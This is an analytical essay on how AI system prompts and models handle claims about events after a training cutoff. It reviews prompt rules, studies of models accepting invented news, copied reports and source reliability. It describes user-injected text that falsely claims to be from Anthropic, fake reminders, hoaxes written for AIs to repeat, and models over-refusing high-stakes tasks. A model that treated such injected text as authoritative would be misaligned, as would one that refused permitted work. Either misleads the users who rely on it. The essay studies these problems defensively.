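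Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains three versions of the Opus 5 prompt, dated July 24, October 30 and November 9, 2026. Under all three, the model "neither confirms nor denies" claims from after May 2026 that it can't verify without search. When asked who holds an office, it should give the latest name it knows, say it may be outdated and suggest a web search. The Fable 5.1 prompt of September 1 has the same rules with a June 2026 cutoff.

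### True and invented updates under each prompt

A user might tell each model that the World Health Organization has a new director-general. The claim may be true or may refer to the invented appointment of Marta Quintela. The table shows how a model following each prompt would respond.

| Prompt | Without search, true or invented | With search, true update | With search, invented update |
|---|---|---|---|
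| Opus 3, July 2024 | Answer as someone in August 2023 would | No rule | No rule |
| Haiku 4.5, October 2025 | Neither agree nor deny; suggest search | Read literally, still neither agree nor deny | Read literally, still neither agree nor deny |
| Sonnet 4.5, autumn 2025 | No separate rule | Search first; report the coverage evenhandedly | Search first; report what it finds, if anything, evenhandedly |
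| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Neither agree nor deny; suggest search | Agree if the search verifies it | Deny if the search refutes it; otherwise stay neutral |
| Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, 2026 | Neither confirm nor deny; suggest search | Confirm if the search verifies it | Deny if the search refutes it; otherwise stay neutral |

The search entries in the last two rows are inferences from the published text, because Anthropic hasn't published its instructions for those chats.

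Without search, a model following the neutral rule would show zero discrimination, because it would accept neither the real appointment nor the invented one. It still wouldn't repeat the Quintela story as fact or tell users, as ChatGPT did, that the capture of Maduro never happened. But users wouldn't learn whether a report is true.

When the model can search, its answer depends on what it finds and how it weighs the results. Under the Sonnet 4.5 prompt, the model should avoid overconfident claims about "the validity of search results or lack thereof". It should therefore not treat a single article about Quintela as proof that a claim is true, or an empty search as proof that it is false.

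This is sensible for an obscure appointment but could be too cautious for a president's death. A model that presented the rabies hoax evenhandedly, despite the lack of other coverage, would give the hoax too much credit. The word "overconfident" still allows a firm denial when the evidence is strong enough.

The Opus 5 prompt doesn't define what counts as verifying a news report. It is more specific about children's medicines. In the October and November versions, a model with search should find the product's label and confirm it against an official copy, such as the one on DailyMed, a US government database of drug labels. A model without search shouldn't give a dose from memory. Ten websites repeating a false dose wouldn't satisfy this rule, because it requires an official copy. A similar rule could cover some news. For example, a journal's website can usually show whether the journal has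 withdrawn a trial.

### Claims that the rules miss

The neutral rule applies to claims about events after a stated date, but the model's training data may cover some of those events. Haiku 4.5 should stay neutral on anything after January 2025, although its training data run to July 2025. It may therefore decline to say whether a claim about April 2025 is true, even if its training data contain the answer.

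The neutral rule has the opposite problem with events just before the date. It doesn't apply if a user tells Opus 5 that a journal withdrew a trial in April 2026, even though the model may have read very little about that month. The prompt includes an instruction to admit uncertainty about things the model recalls, but none for unfamiliar claims that someone else supplies. In FutureBench, several models accepted false claims about unfamiliar older events almost as often as false claims about recent ones. A rule based on the model's knowledge instead of a date would cover both kinds of claim.

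Anthropic uses such a rule elsewhere in the Fable 5.1 prompt. The model may reproduce a poem only if it first appeared before 1929, and it should rely on its own knowledge of the date "rather than the person's say-so", declining if it is unsure. This works because the model's training data probably covers many old poems. It would work badly for news, because the model would be unsure about nearly everything after its training cutoff.

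The published prompts also don't cover claims that are only the background to a task. A user might ask for a briefing on how Quintela's appointment will change the World Health Organization. The model could write it without confirming that she got the job, much as Zhang and Stadie's models based forecasts on invented events. A cautious model could state the assumption at the top of the briefing, but the neutral rule doesn't include this step.

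### The notice in the Opus 5 prompt

The Opus 5 prompt of July 24, 2026, includes a notice about two other Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic released both on June 9 and suspended access three days later to comply with export controls from the US Department of Commerce. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1.

These events all happened after Opus 5's cutoff, and according to the notice, the model "knows about them only from this notice". If asked, the model should confirm the events "accurately and matter-of-factly". Because there may have been later developments, it should also search for newer information when it can, and otherwise suggest that the person check Anthropic's site. The notice stayed the same in the October and November versions.

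Without the notice, the neutral rule would have applied, and a user who asked whether Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 in June would have learned only that the model couldn't say. Willison (2026), who quoted the notice in August, thought it was meant to prevent incorrect answers about the export controls. The instruction not to deny the suspension suggests that Anthropic was worried specifically about denials. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) compares system prompts to warning signs, which often hint at something that has already gone wrong. That may be true here, but the notice doesn't show that any model had denied the suspension.

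The notice helps the model judge some false claims as well as the true one. In one invented example, a user says that the controls were still in force on July 10. The model can reject this because the notice gives the date on which the department lifted them. In another invented example, a user says that the department imposed new controls in September. The model can't tell from the notice whether this is true, so it should search, or stay neutral and point to Anthropic's site. The claim's resemblance to the events in the notice is no reason to believe it.

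Fable 5.1's prompt has no such notice. Its June 2026 cutoff is later than most of these events, but only slightly, so it may have learned little about the suspension. Anthropic had allowed for this problem in its autumn 2025 prompts for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. They included a notice that Donald Trump had won the 2024 election and taken office on January 20, 2025, although both models had a stated cutoff at the end of that month.

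### A trusted channel and a plausible claim

The content of the Opus 5 notice gives the model little reason to believe it. Someone could easily have invented the story of a company withdrawing two models three days after their release because of government controls that ended within weeks. The exact dates and the link to a statement don't prove the story true, because a false notice could include both.

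The model can trust the notice because it arrives in the system prompt, which Anthropic writes for its own apps. If a user pasted the same words into the chat, they would be just as plausible, but anyone could have written them, so the model should stay neutral until it can check them.

The prompts warn that users can add text to their own messages inside tags that "could even claim to be from Anthropic", so a label naming Anthropic doesn't prove that Anthropic wrote the text. The Opus 4.5 prompt advised caution only if such text encouraged the model to act against its values, which might not have covered a false news report. The Opus 5 prompt advises caution about tagged text generally, and "especially" when it conflicts with the model's values, so it covers a false news report even if the report asks for nothing harmful.

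In long conversations, Anthropic adds a reminder of the model's instructions to the end of the user's message, which makes fake reminders placed there harder to detect. The prompt lists the reminders Anthropic may send and states that none will loosen the model's restrictions. This would let the model recognize a fake reminder that grants new permissions, but not one that falsely reports someone's appointment.

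The system prompt is trustworthy only if its author is. Anthropic knows firsthand when it suspended access to its own models, but it is an interested party on the reasons for a government's decision, and the notice links to Anthropic's own statement. Willison (2026) also reposted Anthropic's June 30 announcement that the department had lifted the controls. The announcement matches the notice but doesn't corroborate it, because both come from Anthropic. When someone else builds software on Claude, they can write the system prompt and could include an invented update.

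Even an honest author has to keep instructions up to date. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) give November 9 as the launch date of Claude Fable 5.2, and the Opus 5 prompt of the same day already lists that model. The prompt also explains why a question meant for Fable 5 may go to Opus 5 instead, and calls this situation "very recent!" Anthropic wrote that passage in July and left it unchanged in November. The export-control notice has aged better because it includes exact dates and an instruction to look for later news.

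## Which rules of deference survive invented news

Under Anthropic's neutral rule, a model without search doesn't repeat an invented death as fact, but it also doesn't confirm a real one. A better deference rule has to rely on something that differs between true and false reports. A recent date is a poor choice because anyone inventing a report can include one.

### What a recent date adds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. The odds that a claim is true after a report equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the report is if the claim is true than if it is false.

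Suppose a novelist had a 5% chance of dying between a model's training cutoff and today, or odds of 1 to 19. A user then pastes in a report of her death from a little-known website. If the site is 20 times more likely to publish such a report when she has died than when she is alive, the odds rise to 20 to 19, a probability of about 51%. These numbers are made up, but they show how one weak report can make an unlikely death about as likely as not.

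Suppose the report also says that she died last Tuesday. The date changes the odds only if true reports carry recent dates more often than false ones do. A reporter covering a real death gives its date, but a hoaxer can easily add the same date. The date's likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, so it barely changes the odds.

Economists call statements of this kind cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes it as communication that the receiver can't verify and in which the sender can lie without direct costs. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Sobel and Crawford (1982) analysed a better-informed sender whose message is followed by a receiver's action that affects them both. They showed that, in one sense, such messages are more informative when the two have more similar preferences. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give the extreme cases. If sender and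 receiver want the same outcome, the sender can reveal everything and the receiver can believe it. If one always gains what the other loses, the messages are no more informative than babbling.

A newspaper that wants to inform its readers has little reason to misstate a date. A hoaxer wants people to believe the story whether or not it is true, so the date he gives is no evidence of its truth, and an unsigned passage doesn't show a model which of the two wrote it. Cheap talk is an inexact comparison, because a news site that invents a death may lose its readers' trust. But that can happen only if readers know who published the story, which is a reason to give weight to the source and not to the date.

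If a rule makes a model more willing to accept claims about events after its cutoff, it also gives liars a reason to use later dates. Suppose that at first 30% of the true claims and 30% of the false claims reaching the model concern such events. If the false share then rises to 90% while the true share stays at 30%, the likelihood ratio falls from 1 to one third, and a recent date becomes a reason for doubt. Members of the Reddit group r/poisonai already write hoaxes for AI models to repeat, although they probably don't choose their dates with any model's cutoff in mind.

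### What a recent date explains

A good reply to this argument is that the date explains why the event is missing from the model's training data, even though it is weak evidence of whether the report is true.

People often reject a surprising claim because they would have heard about it if it were true. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg examined this reasoning in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). A later article, *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, illustrates it with a woman in Manhattan who overhears that Canada has declared war on the United States. She rejects the claim because the New York Times would have reported it. According to the article, Goldberg gives five conditions under which a belief like hers is reliable enough to count as knowledge:

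- Some source covers matters of this kind.
- The source covers them reliably.
- Enough time has passed for it to report the event.
- The person has come across no such report.
- The person would have come across one if it existed.

A model without search fails the last condition for any event after its training cutoff. Even if newspapers covered the novelist's death thoroughly, their articles appeared too late to be in the training data, so the fact that the model has no record of her death is not evidence that she is alive.

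The argument and the reply are compatible. If a claimed event is dated after the model's training cutoff, its absence from the training data should not count against the claim, but the date should not count in the claim's favor either. For an obscure event, the date should make almost no difference, because the event's absence would be very weak evidence against the claim even if the date were before the cutoff.

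When a model can search, the absence of other reports can be evidence against a story. If a president supposedly died yesterday and a search finds no other report of the death, that is strong evidence that the story is false. Finding no other report would be much weaker evidence against a story that a minor novelist had died.

True events can also go unreported for reasons other than obscurity. The article on racial injustice describes a white worker in Detroit in the 1980s who hears that the police keep stopping Black drivers without cause. He rejects the claim because he assumes the Detroit Free Press would have reported it. He is wrong, because prejudice made such reports less likely to appear or to reach him. A model that treated missing coverage as disproof would make the same mistake about any subject that newspapers neglect.

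### A thousand recent claims

The rates that Lai and Huang measured on post-cutoff events show that a model's acceptance of a claim can be poor evidence that the claim is true. Suppose GPT-5.1 receives 1,000 recent claims, 50 of them false. At its baseline rates, it would accept about 826 of the 950 true claims and 46 of the 50 false ones. False claims would make up 5.3% of the claims it accepted, compared with 5% of those it received.

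The table shows the same calculation for two other models and for the Verify prompt, which told the models to check the passage and then either rely on it or abstain.

| Model and prompt | True claims accepted, of 950 | False claims accepted, of 50 | False share of accepted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, baseline | 826 | 46 | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.1, Verify | 741 | 46 | 5.8% |
| o4-mini, baseline | 819 | 40 | 4.7% |
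| o4-mini, Verify | 795 | 47 | 5.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, baseline | 680 | 36 | 5.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Verify | 532 | 30 | 5.4% |

With Verify, GPT-5.1 would accept about 85 fewer true claims but still accept almost all the false claims it accepts without Verify. Claude 3.7 would accept about five fewer false claims, but also 148 fewer true ones.

The rates come from single passages without sources, and the small rises above 5% may only reflect how Gemini wrote those passages. The 5% share of false claims is an assumption, and an attacker can raise it. If half of the claims were false, about 51% of those GPT-5.1 accepted would be false.

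When a model accepts a claim, the odds that the claim is true are multiplied by the model's acceptance rate for true claims divided by its rate for false ones. For GPT-5.1 at baseline, this ratio is 86.9 ÷ 92.0, or about 0.94. A model would have to accept true claims about five times as often as false ones to reduce the false share from 5% of all claims to 1% of accepted claims.

### Accepting, denying and abstaining

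Suppose two novelists, Clara Venning and Edwin Harrow, were alive at a model's cutoff, and only Venning has died since. For each novelist, a user pastes in a short report of their death from a little-known website and asks the model when they died. The table shows what the model would do under each of five possible rules.

| Rule | Venning has died | Harrow is alive |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Gives the correct date | Repeats the hoax |
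| Deny | Wrongly insists that she is alive | Correctly rejects the report |
| Abstain | Withholds a true report | Withholds a false report |
| Answer conditionally and name the source | Passes on the report with its source | Passes on the hoax with its source |
| Seek corroboration | Confirms the death if it finds independent evidence | Leaves the death unconfirmed, unless copies of the hoax mislead it |

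The case for accepting is that most reports people paste in are probably true, and nobody could learn much by checking everything. Philosophers disagree about what justifies believing other people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists think the justification comes from perception, memory and inference, while anti-reductionists think testimony is itself a source of justification. An anti-reductionist could therefore let the model believe the report about Venning without first establishing that the website is reliable. But accepting gives liars the most to gain, and even a person who trusts others by default needs to notice grounds for doubt. GPT-5.1's rates suggest that it rarely found any in a well-written false passage.

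Denying a claim works when general knowledge almost rules it out, as with the story that Vice President Vance deliberately gave Trump rabies, but it is a bad rule for ordinary deaths. In the worked example, one weak report raised the chance that the novelist was dead from 5% to 51%. A model that denied the death would be wrong about half the time, and more often if the source were more reliable. The model has no evidence from after the cutoff that either writer is alive, and ChatGPT was wrong when it confidently denied Maduro's capture.

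A model that abstains makes no false statement about either writer. Abstaining is best when the model can't search and a mistake would do serious harm, such as when a bank asks whether to freeze a customer's account. But the user learns nothing about Venning or Harrow and may turn to a less careful tool.

### Naming the source

In a conditional answer, the model might say that a particular website reports that Harrow died on Tuesday, but that it can't confirm the report. This is accurate whether or not Harrow has died, and it lets the user check the website. The model can also answer this way without search.

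An answer that makes a claim conditional on its source can still spread a hoax. DuckDuckGo's Search Assist wrote that Trump had "reportedly" died and linked to the site that invented the story, so its answer looked conditional. A better answer would have named the site in the sentence and added that no other outlet had reported the death. Models also drop the condition when they use a claim for another task, such as writing an obituary or forecasting a share price.

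The rule depends on models being willing to tell users about problems with a document. Luo and colleagues also tested this in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*. For each of 86 questions that all five models could answer on their own, a language model wrote a document supporting a wrong answer, in the style of a social media post, an encyclopedia entry or a scientific article. The researchers put these documents into realistic requests, such as updating a personal blog or drafting an official leaflet, and an AI judge scored the responses.

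GPT-5.4 usually did the task, and it corrected the false claim more often than the other models did. Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the others, but when it complied, it was less likely than GPT-5.4 to mention the problem. In a separate multiple-choice test, Gemini and the two open models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the answer, so users who can't see the reasoning wouldn't learn of it.

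Plausible falsehoods are the hardest case for this rule. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. They also attributed statements to the document less clearly when it was written in a more formal style. A report of an invented death can be both plausible and formal.

The test is limited evidence about recent news. The models could already answer the questions correctly, so false documents conflicted with what they had learned, whereas the news about Harrow would only be unconfirmed. The plausibility scores came from the models themselves, and the AI judge sometimes recorded a model as flagging a conflict even when the document supported the correct answer. Luo and colleagues also used no system prompt, so their results don't show how much an instruction to name the source would help.

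### Weighing the source

Naming the website helps the user, but the model could also use the name, trusting a report from a careful newspaper more than one from an unknown site. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this. The researchers asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. After each answer, they told the model that a named news site gave a certain figure and asked for its current answer.

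The site's figure was the correct one multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. The experimenters used a composite of existing ratings to choose 132 real sites, including popular and obscure ones of both high and low reliability. Because they assigned figures to sites at random, they could measure the effect of a site's reliability separately from the accuracy of its claim. The experiment had nearly 670,000 trials.

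A site's reliability had almost no effect on how much the models changed their answers. When a more reliable and a less reliable site gave the same figure for the same question, the models made the larger change for the more reliable site 51% or 52% of the time (chance would give 50%). The size of the change had a correlation of 0.03 with a site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Both correlations are tiny, so saying that the models followed popular sites would be an exaggeration.

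Newer and larger models were better at moving toward correct figures and resisting wrong ones, but no better at favouring reliable sites. GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers when a site contradicted them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept 53%.

Part of the problem is that the models don't use the information they have about the sites. When the experimenters asked them to rate each site's reliability before answering again, their ratings agreed moderately with the published ones (a correlation of 0.41). The correlation between published reliability and the size of the change rose to about 0.09. With the models' own ratings in place of the published ones, it was 0.46, so the problem lies partly in inaccurate ratings and partly in answers that don't follow those ratings. Asking for a rating first takes little extra work and seems to help a little.

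Ashkinaze and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier on numerical questions, none of which involved news from after the training cutoff. The models kept their original answers in nearly half of the trials, which left fewer chances for a good source to make a difference. They used outside claims best on the sets of questions where their own answers were already most accurate. This is discouraging for recent news, because models have few accurate answers about events after the cutoff.

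### Seeking corroboration

Of the five rules, only seeking corroboration gives the model new evidence, so it has the best chance of distinguishing Venning's case from Harrow's. Suppose a second little-known site learned of Venning's death by phoning her publisher. Its report would multiply the odds by 20 again, from 20:19 to 400:19, a probability of about 95%. If the second site had copied the first, the odds would stay at 20:19.

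The amount of corroboration a model should require depends on how much harm a mistake would do. It should treat a claim as true when the odds that it is true exceed the harm of accepting a false claim divided by the harm of holding back a true one. In casual conversation the two harms may be about equal, so slightly better than even odds are enough. A newspaper might consider a false obituary 20 times worse than a late one, so it would need odds of 20 to 1. Two independent reports of Venning's death would reach those odds, but one would not.

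Improbable claims need more evidence because they start from lower odds. If the chance that a president had died from the vice president's bite was one in a million, the same two reports would raise it only to about one in 2,500. The lack of any other coverage would then lower it.

Luo and colleagues found little sign that models raise their standards when more is at stake. Only GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 complied less often with high-stakes requests than with low-stakes ones, and models flagged the false claim about equally often in both kinds of request.

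This rule also has drawbacks. Many true stories start with a single report, so the model may be late to confirm Venning's death, and a strict version would reject genuine news, as Zhang and Stadie's filters did. Without search, the model can only abstain or answer conditionally. Even with search, it may not use what it finds. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) uses 225 facts that changed after February 16, 2026 to examine why models with search tools fail to use available evidence. A model that kept the outdated answer would retrieve Venning's obituary and still describe her as alive.

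### Copies that look independent

A liar can publish the same story on several sites, and honest newspapers also copy one another. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-identical text and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. This is probably an underestimate, because their sample left out most of the collection. Among 150 matched pairs, the most common causes were news agency stories (52) and sharing between newspapers with the same owner (40), while 27 pairs were false matches.

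They then tested whether language models treat copies of a claim as confirmation. They used 80 false claims about invented people. As with invented updates, the models had no knowledge to check these claims against. The table shows the percentage of claims that each model judged true.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three different wordings | Three identical copies, with a note that they share one source |
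|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 34 | 74 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 97 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 100 | 0 |

Copies greatly increased acceptance by the two small models, which largely ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted most single reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rose from 64% to 76%, which could be chance, and fell to zero when the prompt included the note. But it accepted every claim backed by three differently worded reports, and still accepted 36% when the experimenters noted that these were rewrites of one story.

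The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so additional reports made them more confident but no better at telling the two apart. The option to answer "unsure" helped only at first. Gemini 2.5 Pro was unsure about 89% of the false claims after one report and none of them after three differently worded reports.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, found that most models gave repeated messages much less weight than the effect of a single message would predict, which suggests that many models detect exact repetition. The results are compatible if a model recognises identical text but treats new wording as a new source. The same study found that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives a message, even when nothing verifies the source. Someone spreading a hoax could exploit both tendencies by rewriting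 it for each site and crediting a different reporter each time.

A better test of independence is where each report got its information. An evaluation prompt in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) instructs a model to trace every source to its "evidence root", such as an interview, a measurement or a dataset. Ten articles based on one press release share one root, and a summary of what "multiple outlets report" has no root of its own. This test works only if the articles reveal where their information came from, and a hoaxer can easily invent an interview.

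Software can remove some copies before the model reads them. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into about 15,000 real articles and let the model see only one report from each group of copies. Without this filter, phi4 accepted between 57% and 67% of false claims. With it, phi4 accepted 9% when the reports were plain copies, 14% when they were rewrites and 34% when they were rewrites with invented details. The filter also reduced the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2.

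The method recognised only 17% of the ordinary news stories that shared a source but little text, and it can't detect sites that agree on a lie and write it up separately. The study is a preprint from a small company, and its models are old. Still, it shows that requiring two or three reports before accepting a claim is unsafe unless something checks where the reports came from.

### Judging how improbable a claim is

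A model has to recognise improbable claims before it can demand more evidence for them. It may have no recent facts to use, but the wording of a claim can help a little. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* tested a briefing on the persuasion strategies common in 214,646 fact-checked claims, such as appeals to authority, fear and conspiracy theories. The briefing included a reminder that a claim's use of such a strategy doesn't show that it is false.

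The main test used GPT-4o-mini and eight events from after its October 2023 cutoff. GPT-4o wrote 240 false claims about them, and the researchers compiled 40 true ones from news and official sources. GPT-4o-mini rated each claim's believability from 1 to 7, answering in turn as each of 50 simulated American adults.

Without a briefing, the model rated true claims 0.77 points more credible than false ones on average. The full briefing widened the gap to 2.06 points by raising the ratings of true claims and lowering those of false ones. For false claims that the model reported having no factual basis to judge, the gap rose from 0.28 to 1.66 points. Asking the model whether each claim was accurate, to the best of its knowledge, made no difference to the overall gap.

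Without the reminder, a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, became more suspicious of true claims but not of false ones, and its gap on claims it had no basis to judge fell from 0.88 to 0.44. With the reminder, the gap rose to 1.96. A warning about manipulation can therefore do harm if the model treats every emotional or authoritative sentence as a sign of lying.

People gained less from the same briefing. In an experiment with 749 American adults, it widened the average gap by 0.23 points, which could be due to chance. The estimated increase was 0.42 points for claims on unfamiliar topics, and belief in true claims didn't fall.

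These results are encouraging, but GPT-4o wrote all the false claims, while the true ones came from news and official sources, so the briefing may have helped partly by drawing attention to GPT-4o's style. Both tested models are also small and old, and rating a claim as more believable is not the same as accepting it and acting on it.

The researchers also let GPT-4o use the playbook to write more convincing falsehoods. The briefing more than offset the advantage the playbook gave them, but the test included no true claims, and no condition asked GPT-4o to avoid persuasion altogether. A report that Edwin Harrow died at his home in Cork on Tuesday, aged 81, contains no threat or conspiracy, so the briefing would probably give a model little reason to doubt it. The model would still have to find out whether his publisher, his family or a reporter who had spoken to them had confirmed the death.
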